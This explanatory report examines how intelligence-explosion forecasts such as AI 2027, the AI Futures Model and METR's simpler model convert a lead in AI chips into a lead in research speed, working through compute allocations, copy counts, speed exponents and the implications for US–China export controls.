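# How intelligence explosion scenarios turn a compute lead into a research-speed lead

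## What is the claim that more chips mean faster AI research?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In several detailed scenarios of such a period, computer chips let a company train bigger models and also speed up its research, because the same chips run both the AI models that work as researchers and their experiments. A lab or country that starts with more chips in these scenarios therefore pulls ahead in ideas as well as hardware, and its lead keeps growing.

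"Compute" means the processing power of AI chips, counted either in chips or in the operations they perform. In this report, the leader is the lab or country with more compute, and the laggard is the one with less.

### What a lab does with its chips

An AI lab uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into producing a finished model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as many. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas before the lab commits to a large training run. For example, a researcher might train two small models on different mixes of data and compare them. Inference compute runs models that have already been trained, whether they are answering chatbot users or writing code for the lab's own engineers.

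AI labs use more of their research compute for experiments and other work than for final training runs. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI notes the same pattern at other labs. Serving customers does not necessarily take the larger share of compute either. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of which, by estimate, went to serving customers. So labs already have a large pool of chips for research, and they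 can enlarge it by buying more.

In the scenarios, the pool of compute for experiments grows. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projects that a leading lab will increase the share of its compute used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027, when another 6% will run AI researchers. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess. For 2024, it assigns 40% of compute to training runs, far more than Epoch AI's estimate allows, though Epoch AI counts only runs that produced released models.

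### Better methods, and how to measure them

Models also improve through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that let a lab reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. One measure in the paper is the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text. That compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

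Multiplying the two sources of improvement gives effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

If methods from 2025 are ten times as efficient as those from 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ operations with the 2025 methods achieves as much as a run of 10²⁷ operations with the 2020 methods.

The formula helps separate two advantages that are easy to confuse. If a leader has four times the laggard's chips, equally efficient methods and the same share of chips in training, it has four times the effective compute. If its chips also help it find methods twice as efficient as the laggard's, it has eight times the effective compute. The claim that more chips mean faster AI research is about the extra factor of two, which comes from research.

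An automated researcher is a running copy of an AI model that does research work a human would otherwise do. A lab can double the number of copies as soon as it has enough free chips, which is much faster than it could double its staff of excellent human researchers. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3 in March 2027. The story equates this workforce with 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed.

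That workforce makes the company's algorithmic progress only four times as fast. Four is the scenario's "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish, which is one reason a huge workforce can produce a modest multiplier.

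The multiplier also measures speed relative to ordinary research, and it covers only algorithms. *AI 2027* treats algorithms as about half of ordinary AI progress and growth in compute as the other half. If algorithmic progress runs ten times as fast and compute grows at its normal pace, total progress is about five times normal. A high multiplier also doesn't increase the number of possible discoveries. If ordinary research would exhaust the possible improvements in five to ten years, a multiplier of 100 would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then flatten.

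### The argument as a chain

With these terms the argument takes four links, and they are not all of the same kind.

1. More chips run more automated researchers and more experiments. This is arithmetic. If a copy of some model occupies eight chips, 8,000 chips run a thousand copies and 16,000 run two thousand. The same goes for experiments of a fixed size, provided the lab gives the extra chips to research and not to its customers.
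2. More researchers and more experiments speed up algorithmic progress. This is an empirical assumption, and most of the dispute is about it. Two thousand copies might find good ideas twice as fast as one thousand, or they might find mostly the same ideas.
3. Faster algorithmic progress improves the models. Part of this follows from the definition, since doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles effective compute. How much better the resulting model is at research is an empirical matter. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that models get better at narrow optimization tasks without getting better at every kind of discovery.
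4. Improved models do research faster still. This is empirical as well, and it closes the loop, because the better models now do the work in link 2.

The strength of such a loop is the product of the responses at each step. Suppose a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's capabilities by 5%, and a 5% gain in capabilities raises the pace of research by 2%. Then a 10% gain in efficiency produces a 2% gain in the pace of research, even if either step looks strong by itself.

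Whether the loop can sustain an acceleration without growth in compute or staff is a separate question from whether more chips speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, to sustain one, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they see it increasing. A compute lead could still matter a great deal below that threshold, because a lab with more chips might research faster than its rival year after year, even if neither had an intelligence explosion.

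The leader keeps pulling further ahead only if its extra research speed outweighs whatever the laggard gains by coming second. The laggard runs the same feedback loop with fewer chips, but it can learn from what the leader has already found to work. Accounts of how a compute lead becomes a growing research lead often leave out this condition.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of this loop is much older than AI chips. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues quote the passage but dispute the word "unquestionably". If new ideas get harder to find, or if a scarce input limits the loop, a machine that can design its successor may not set off an explosion. Good was also writing about how clever the machine is, not how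 many copies of it its owner can run.

That question became central with Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, which the American funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this would take a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, and his model simulates how quickly the world would get there. In the simulation, AI systems take over a growing share of the tasks in software and hardware research, and the model includes the compute available to run them. In Davidson's best-guess case, the transition takes about 12 years when only human effort drives research, and about five when AI automation contributes.

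Those figures depend on Davidson's explicit assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to build human-level AI with 2020 methods, and that later research only reduces the amount needed. They also describe a single frontier. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson's plainer account of the same work, likewise covers how fast capabilities rise overall. Comparing rivals requires running the loop twice, with different numbers of chips.

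### The claim in a story and in a policy paper

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents this claim as a story. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, including some smuggled and some older chips, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The Chinese government responds by pooling the country's researchers and chips around DeepCent. OpenBrain is already using its models to speed up its own research. They multiply its research speed by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 3 in January 2027, with a model named Agent-2.

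In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By August DeepCent is running the stolen model and has trained it further, but it still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent's research-speed multiplier is 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain, and DeepCent is two months behind.

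Calendar months become a poor measure of a lead once research speeds up. Here, the lead has shrunk in months but grown in research progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, six months contain nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Two months in which the multiplier climbs from 10 to 25 contain between 20 and 50 months of it.

Having half the chips can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between 25 and 10, because OpenBrain also has a newer model by August and the story does not separate the two causes. The numbers are forecasts, not records of any lab. AI 2027 says that its forecasts become substantially more uncertain after 2026, and that the 2027 part of the story could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster.

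Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the same claim about real countries. It sketches two futures for competition between the United States and China, one in which American policy protects the country's lead in compute and one in which it fails to. Anthropic argues that algorithmic improvements multiply compute but cannot replace it, in reply to the common worry that a chip shortage will push Chinese labs to innovate their way around it. Finding those improvements also takes compute, because labs with more of it can run more experiments. This feedback loop strengthens as models do more of the research themselves. "In short, compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage," the company writes, and it argues that this in turn produces a durable lead in AI.

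This version relies first on experiments and second on automated researchers, so it does not depend on a fully automated lab. The passage supports it with reasoning but gives no data on how many improvements an extra experiment yields, and "compounds" is a stronger claim than "helps". Anthropic also has a stake in the claim because it competes with the Chinese labs in question. The paper puts the best American systems only "at least several months" ahead, which needs explaining given the large American lead in chips. It attributes the narrow lead to Chinese labs having talented staff, getting around the chip restrictions and copying from American models.

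Anthropic appears to apply the idea to its own business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of the business plan. On that reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to build such AI.

### Why export controls depend on it

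The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. How much those restrictions accomplish depends heavily on whether chips affect the speed of research. If chips only limit the size of the models a country can train and the number of users it can serve, a shortage is a fairly steady handicap, and the laggard can work on better methods in the meantime. If chips also limit the speed of research, the shortage slows that work too. The laggard then loses more than a year's worth of chips from a year of restrictions, and early restrictions do more than late ones. Anthropic thinks tighter controls, together with action against copying, might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

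In *AI 2027*, the Chinese and American governments both act as though more chips mean faster research. This belief makes a chip shortage more alarming to the side that faces it. New chip restrictions lead Chinese leaders to expect the gap to widen, and the hawks among them urge action against Taiwan, where one company makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. American officials draw up plans to give OpenBrain its domestic competitors' data centers, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

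There are three objections to the claim that more chips mean faster AI research. Research may hit bottlenecks, such as human judgment or good data, that more chips do little to relieve. Methods may also spread, and Epoch AI points out that a rival who learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of what the exploration cost. Finally, a laggard may copy the leader's models, by stealing them or by training on their outputs, and so gain much of what the leader discovered without owning the leader's chips.

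## How do the models turn chips into research output?

Forecasters convert chips into research output in two stages. They first calculate how many automated researchers and experiments a stock of chips can run, which is mostly engineering arithmetic. Then they estimate how much these speed up research, using formulas from economics and a good deal of judgment.

### From chips to copies

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* covers the first stage. It measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and divides a leading lab's chips among six uses.

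| Use of compute | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total, in H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 7 million | 15 million |

Experiments gain the most compute. Their share of the lab's chips grows almost ninefold while the total grows 60-fold, so experiment compute goes from about 10,000 H100 equivalents to more than 5 million. The share for running AI researchers stops at 6%. Dean expects research labor to be abundant by then and experiment compute to be scarce. To run more researchers, the lab would have to take chips from other uses.

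Six percent of the 7 million H100 equivalents in early 2027 is about 400,000. Dean assumes that the lab runs its AI researchers on a specialized chip of its own design, with the processing power of 100 H100s. The lab then has about 4,000 of these chips for its AI researchers, and memory determines what it can do with them.

1. The model has 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At half a byte each, they fill 5 terabytes.
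2. Copies running on the same chips share the parameters, but each needs about 25 gigabytes of its own to keep track of the text it is working on.
3. Suppose the lab spreads the model over groups of four chips, and each group runs 300 copies. It has 1,000 groups, and so 300,000 copies.
4. AI models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every copy to produce one more token, a group has to read the parameters and the working memory of all 300 copies, or 12.5 terabytes. Four chips read 2,880 terabytes per second, so each copy produces about 230 tokens per second.

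This matches Dean's forecast for the quarter of 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, or roughly 20 times the speed of human thought. For the end of the year, Dean's table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, but the forecast's summary gives about a million.

A lab can also run fewer copies at higher speed. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialized chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but reduces total output by more than 90%.

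The second stage converts the number of AI copies into research speed. *AI 2027* takes this stage from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which relies largely on judgment. *Takeoff Forecast* describes a "superhuman coder", an AI system that needs only 5% of a company's compute to run 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would then go about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because teams would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. For an AI that also matches the best human researchers at those last two tasks, they estimate that algorithmic progress would go 25 times faster, based mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical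 scenarios.

These multipliers assume that the lab adds little compute, so they give no value for an extra chip.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a model in December 2025 that includes chips in its formulas. Its earlier timelines model counted only labor as an input to algorithmic progress. Adding experiment compute delayed the predicted date of full coding automation by about a year.

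In the AI Futures Model, a lab divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coders. The coders' chips add to the work of the human programmers, but only on the types of task that AI is already capable of doing. Extra work on one type of task does little to make up for missing work on another, so the slowest tasks hold back the total. That total is coding labor, L. The rest of the calculation takes five steps:

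- adjusted labor = L^0.5
- adjusted compute = C^0.65
- throughput = (a × adjusted compute^ρ + (1 − a) × adjusted labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)
- research effort = T × throughput
- rate of algorithmic progress = research effort × S^(1 − β)

The exponent of 0.5 on labor is the parallelization penalty, the loss from adding researchers in parallel instead of making each one faster. A hundred times as many coders count as only ten times the labor. The formula also assumes that each doubling of the workforce helps by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this common assumption. If only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once, the formula overstates how much the largest groups of copies contribute.

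C is experiment compute, which has its own diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.65, ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much.

The third step combines compute and labor into experiment throughput, roughly how fast the lab runs experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor, and the parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. The group's median estimate of ρ is about −0.155, which makes compute and labor slight complements, so more of one raises the value of the other. If the weights are equal, a hundred times as many coders with the same experiment compute would make throughput about 2.9 times as high, and no number of coders could make it more than about 87 times as high.

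T is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the second gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. AI taste improves with effective compute. AIs replace the researchers they can outdo, and the lab's taste is the average of whoever remains. That average therefore rises slowly while AIs replace only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AIs' judgment.

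The model multiplies throughput by taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort on the same chips. Better taste is therefore not subject to the bottleneck that limits the gains from extra coders. A laggard with half the leader's throughput could in principle keep up by choosing its experiments twice as well, and by the model's figures, taste varies enough among human researchers to make this possible.

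The last step is a version of a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas. S is algorithmic efficiency, and β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as S rises. If β is 0.5 and algorithms are 100 times as efficient as at the start, the lab needs ten times the research effort to keep improving them by the same percentage each year. Effective compute rises with S. It determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its taste is, and the loop repeats.

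### Where the numbers come from

Only some of the model's parameters rest on data, and the group describes the others as intuitive guesses. The throughput figures come from estimates of what would happen to human researchers in extreme situations, such as having a tenth of their experiment compute or unlimited coding labor. The group's 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. Without more chips for experiments, a vast fleet of automated coders could therefore speed up a lab's research only a little or enormously. Automated researchers might also coordinate better than people or design experiments that use less compute, but the model applies the same parallelization penalty to automated and human researchers.

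The evidence on taste is thin too. A survey with 12 respondents somewhat supports the assumption that the value of a researcher's experiments grows exponentially with skill, at least within the human range. The model extrapolates beyond that range to skill levels nobody has observed. An AI three times as far above the median as the best humans would get about 50 times the median researcher's value from each experiment, before the model's upper limits on taste apply. The group based its estimate of how quickly AI taste improves on how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures.

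AI Futures Project has revised the model twice in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) responded to faster progress in coding by moving Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. It made only minor changes to the parameters for what comes after.

In the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland raised his figure for the best researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4, and for the slope at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. He did so because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organization. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 model matched human experts on research-taste tasks that have checkable answers. Halstead puts the slope at 2.69 and Kokotajlo puts it at 3, so three of the model's builders still disagree about one of its most influential parameters.

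Under the same revision, a better algorithm improves the lab's AIs only after the lab trains a model with it, rather than at once as in the earlier version. This delay makes a very fast transition from automated coding to superintelligence less likely.

### METR's simpler version

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found it too complex and too sensitive to some of them. One parameter, for how quickly AI moves on to longer coding tasks, could by itself shift the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, gets by with eight parameters. Its central formula is:

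rate of algorithmic progress = (H ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

H is human labor, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so their labor counts double when f is 50% and a hundredfold when it is 99%. C is compute, and S and β mean the same as before. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set the returns to labor and compute. Kwa's assumptions imply that α is about 0.1 to 0.35 and ζ is about 0.5 to 0.9. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

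Kwa's model drops research taste and the number of copies as separate quantities. It assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so much faster than people do theirs that AI never holds up the work. Extra chips still help, because they allow more experiments and raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. But a lab with 600,000 copies has no advantage over a lab with 300,000 if their AIs can do the same tasks, so most of the arithmetic that turns chips into copies doesn't matter in this model.

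The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Much of that growth comes from chips. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold per year until 2029. With these exponents, this increase in compute multiplies research output by about 1.6 to 2.3 each year. Automating 99% of tasks rather than none multiplies research output by about 1.6 to 5 in total.

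Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls the parameter values basically educated guesses. Some assumptions are deliberately conservative, such as the rule that AI never automates everything. The model probably can't be tested against past data, because AI did very little of this research before 2025.

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is reassuring about the model's details, but the two models are not independent. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took the parameter values partly from other forecasting models, so the simplified model would still contain any error common to all of them.

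The relative importance of labor and compute has only a modest effect on Kwa's dates, because both inputs grow quickly in every simulation. It would matter more in a comparison of two rivals with equally good staff and very different numbers of chips, because the exponent on compute directly affects how far apart their research speeds are. Neither set of simulations includes that comparison, since both models follow a single leading project.

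### What extra chips buy directly

If a lab doubles its chips and divides them as before, it doubles the number of AI copies it runs, its experiment compute and the size of its training runs. In the AI Futures Model, doubling the automated coders and the experiment compute raises throughput by at most 57%, because of the model's exponents. The larger training run adds nothing until it finishes and gives the lab a better model.

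More chips do less for the speed of each copy. In the calculation for early 2027, 4,000 specialized chips ran 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. With 8,000 chips and the same number of copies, each copy would produce about 330 tokens per second, because each group of four chips would serve fewer copies. Spreading the model over more chips would speed up each copy further, but communication between the chips eventually becomes the limit, and even a very fast copy has to wait for its experiments to finish.

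Extra copies also don't improve judgment. Ten thousand copies of a model with poor research taste all share that poor taste, so they will run many unpromising experiments. To improve their judgment, the lab needs a better model, which chips can provide only indirectly, through larger training runs or the discovery of better algorithms.

Chips may raise research output through another indirect route, which neither model includes. The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into three parts: throughput, the insight a researcher draws from each observation, and the quality of the exploration. More chips raise throughput, and the extra experiments may also improve taste. Researchers develop taste, a sense of what is worth trying, largely by seeing what has worked, and it goes out of date as methods change. A lab that runs more experiments may therefore improve its taste faster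 and keep it more current. If so, treating taste as depending only on effective compute understates the benefit of a lead in experiment compute.

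## How much faster would a lab with several times the chips go?

The answer depends on two numbers. One is the compute ratio, meaning how many times more chips the leader has for research than the laggard. The other is the compute exponent, the power to which research speed rises with compute:

speed ratio = compute ratio ^ compute exponent

With four times the chips, a lab does research four times as fast if the exponent is 1, twice as fast if it is 0.5, and no faster if it is 0.

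### A country's chips and a lab's chips

The United States has between five and nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at about 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research group Forethought. The writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. These figures describe different years, so they may not conflict.

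But labs do the research, and no lab has all of its country's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute, all American, together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world total. Google owned about a quarter, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly under half of Google's chips. Much of the rest served Google's cloud customers.

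Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If this figure and the 9 to 1 national ratio count the same kind of compute, the Chinese lab must hold a share of its country's chips about 2.6 times as large as the American lab's share. Other pairings give much larger ratios. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab-level ratio can therefore be higher or lower than the national one, depending on how each country's chips are distributed.

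A government can change the compute ratio between leading projects without making more chips, by pooling its companies' compute in one project. *Why America Wins* describes this in the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimates that before any pooling, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI has 5% to 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has barely 1%. China holds 15% in total, and in 2026 it begins concentrating its chips, eventually gathering 10% of the world's compute into a single national project. American compute stays divided among companies, though the leading one grows to 15% or 20% of the world total. The US still has five times as much compute as China, but its leading company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's national project.

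AI Futures Project considers these assumptions conservative, because they combine fast and nearly complete pooling in China with almost none in the United States. If the American government pooled chips too, the ratio would move back toward the national ratio. The market may concentrate some chips even without government action. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of world compute, grow their stock a third faster than the world does, and double their share in two and a half years.

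Pooling also helps explain how a country short of chips can still produce a strong model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that it is harder for export controls to affect individual training runs than to affect an entire ecosystem of companies. China might have too few chips for all its companies but still enough for one of them.

The formula uses research compute, but most published figures cover all the compute a lab uses, so they have to be adjusted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Suppose a leader has 3.5 times as many chips as a laggard and puts half of them into research, while the laggard, which has fewer customers, puts in 80% of its own. The leader then has only about 2.2 times as much research compute as the laggard.

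### Deriving the exponent

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from a simple thought experiment. Imagine that everyone at a lab could do everything ten times faster, from writing code to sitting in meetings, and that the lab also had ten times the compute for experiments. Research would then go about ten times faster. If so, the exponents on labor speed and on compute have to add up to 1. The remaining question is how to divide that 1 between them, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives Greenblatt's current guess:

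research speed = labor speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Greenblatt's rougher version sets both exponents at 0.5, which simplifies the arithmetic. If a lab with human researchers keeps its staff but loses four-fifths of its experiment compute, its research slows by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. With the exponent of 0.45, the factor is 2.1. In both cases, the lab does research a little under half as fast as before.

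If AI systems do the research, losing chips also means losing researchers. A fully automated lab with a fifth of the compute can run only a fifth as many copies of its model. Each copy still works as fast and as well as before. Because of the parallelization penalty, losing four-fifths of the copies slows research less than cutting every copy to a fifth of its speed would.

Greenblatt represents the penalty with another exponent of 0.5. The calculation for an automated lab that loses four-fifths of its chips then goes as follows:

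1. Having a fifth as many researchers is equivalent to having all of them work 5^0.5, or 2.2, times slower.
2. Labor speed itself has an exponent of 0.5, so this slows research by a factor of 2.2^0.5, or 1.5.
3. Having a fifth of the experiment compute slows research by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2, as it did in the human lab.
4. The two losses multiply, and 1.5 × 2.2 is about 3.3.

The compute exponent is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75. Greenblatt's newer exponents give 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45, or about 0.73, which hardly changes the result. The survey answers behind *AI 2027* imply about 0.43 for experiment compute and 0.32 for parallel labor, which also sum to 0.75. The true slowdown might be closer to 3.5, since a lab short of chips may also have to run each copy more slowly, and experiments may matter more once labor is abundant.

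The table applies these exponents to several compute ratios. The middle column uses 0.65, the highest exponent that the AI Futures Model allows for the direct effect of chips.

| Leader's compute ÷ laggard's | Research speed ratio at 0.5 (human researchers) | At 0.65 | At 0.75 (automated researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

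In every cell of the table, the leader's advantage in speed is smaller than its advantage in chips. A lab needs four times its rival's chips to do research twice as fast if the exponent is 0.5, and about two and a half times if it is 0.75. Automation increases the speed lead that a given chip lead produces.

The choice of ratio matters at least as much as the choice of exponent. With the 9 to 1 national ratio applied to automated labs, the formula gives American research more than five times the speed. The result falls to 1.7 times if China is assumed to pool its chips, which makes the ratio 2 to 1.

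The 2 to 1 row also offers a check on *AI 2027*, in which DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses at half its pace. With an exponent of 0.75, DeepCent would progress at about 60% of OpenBrain's pace, and with an exponent of 0.5, at about 70%. So the compute deficit can explain much of the gap, as it does in the story, but OpenBrain's better model has to explain the rest.

### What the ratios leave out

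These are ratios of research speed, and research is only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. Suppose two labs expand their training runs at the same rate, and the leader's algorithmic progress is 2.6 times as fast as the laggard's. The leader's overall progress is then about twice as fast (⅔ × 2.6 + ⅓). If the ratio is 1.9 instead of 2.6, overall progress is 1.6 times as fast.

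The formula also describes a single moment. It assumes that the two labs face equally hard problems, though the lab in front may already have found the easy improvements, and that their staff, whether human or automated, are equally good.

That last assumption may be unfair to China, which could eventually have two to four times as much research talent. *Why America Wins* argues that this would make little difference, because in the *AI 2027* forecasts even a thousandfold increase in talent, with every AI worker as productive as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold.

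I don't think the comparison settles it — rather, the relevant comparison is with the chip lead that talent would have to offset.

After pooling, that lead is only 1.5 or 2 to 1, which makes human-led research 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Greenblatt's rougher formula implies that having four times as many researchers of equal quality also makes research 1.4 times as fast, enough to cancel a twofold lead in chips. The dismissal is more reasonable for automated labs, where the number of human researchers matters much less.

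### Why the AI Futures Model gives a lower exponent

The AI Futures Model raises coding labor to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65, then combines these two terms into throughput. Once coding is automated, a lab with k times the chips has k times the coders and k times the experiment compute, so its labor term grows by a factor of k^0.5 and its compute term by a factor of k^0.65. If both terms grew by the same factor, throughput would grow by that factor too. Throughput therefore grows by a factor between k^0.5 and k^0.65.

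The exponent depends on which input is scarcer, because the scarcer input has more influence on total throughput. A lab with a vast number of automated coders is short of experiment compute, so its exponent is closer to 0.65. With 3.5 times the chips, such a lab would have up to 2.3 times the throughput.

Greenblatt's 0.75 is higher because the thought experiment assumes that ten times the compute gives a tenfold speedup, as if every experiment finished ten times sooner. Real labs mostly get more chips, not faster ones, so they run more experiments in parallel, and some of those will be redundant or will have to wait for the results of others. Greenblatt mentions this problem but doubts that it makes a huge difference. The AI Futures Model accounts for it with the exponent of 0.65. If labor and compute have equal influence, the model's combined exponent is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or about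 0.58. Replacing the 0.65 with 1 gives Greenblatt's 0.75.

However, the model's range covers only throughput. Larger training runs also improve the AIs' research taste, which multiplies throughput, so a compute lead that lasts long enough to train a better AI speeds up research by more than the exponent suggests.

At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute, rather than human or automated labor, is the bottleneck on algorithmic progress. In Greenblatt's formula, this would mean an exponent of 0 on labor and 1 on compute, so a lab with 3.5 times the chips would do research 3.5 times as fast. The paper adopts the assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, which isn't much evidence that it is true.

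### Forethought's figure of 1.9

Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute lead "may amount to something like 1.9x faster research at equal capability", reasoning that research parallelizes imperfectly. This is consistent with research speed growing as roughly the square root of compute, since 3.5^0.5 is 1.87.

That is Greenblatt's exponent for a lab with human researchers. But Parrack argues that more compute provides both more experiments and more AI researchers, and Greenblatt's method gives 2.6 for a fully automated lab. 1.9 is also the bottom of the AI Futures Model's range, which a lab would reach only if extra experiments carried as large a penalty as extra researchers. So 1.9 is reasonable for a lab where people still do most of the research, and cautious for one where AI does. A partly automated lab would fall in between.

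The advantage is 1.9 only if both labs' models are equally capable. If the American lab has better models, its automated researchers are more capable as well as more numerous, so its advantage is larger.

### How little data the exponents rest on

Greenblatt is uncertain about the exponents and considers values of 0.3 to 0.7 for either input somewhat plausible. For a lab with human researchers and 3.5 times the chips, this range gives a speed ratio of 1.5 to 2.4. For an automated lab, it gives 2.3 to 2.9 if the parallelization penalty stays at 0.5. The second range is narrower because chips supply both inputs, so the weight the formula gives each one matters less. The penalty is also uncertain. With Greenblatt's central exponents, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the automated lab's speed ratio from 2.2 to 2.8.

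Greenblatt also limits the formula to changes of less than about 30-fold in either input. That covers the compute ratios between rival labs, but not necessarily the increase in automated labor that both would have. If labor grew by a factor of thousands, experiments might limit progress far more than the formula implies, which would raise the compute exponent.

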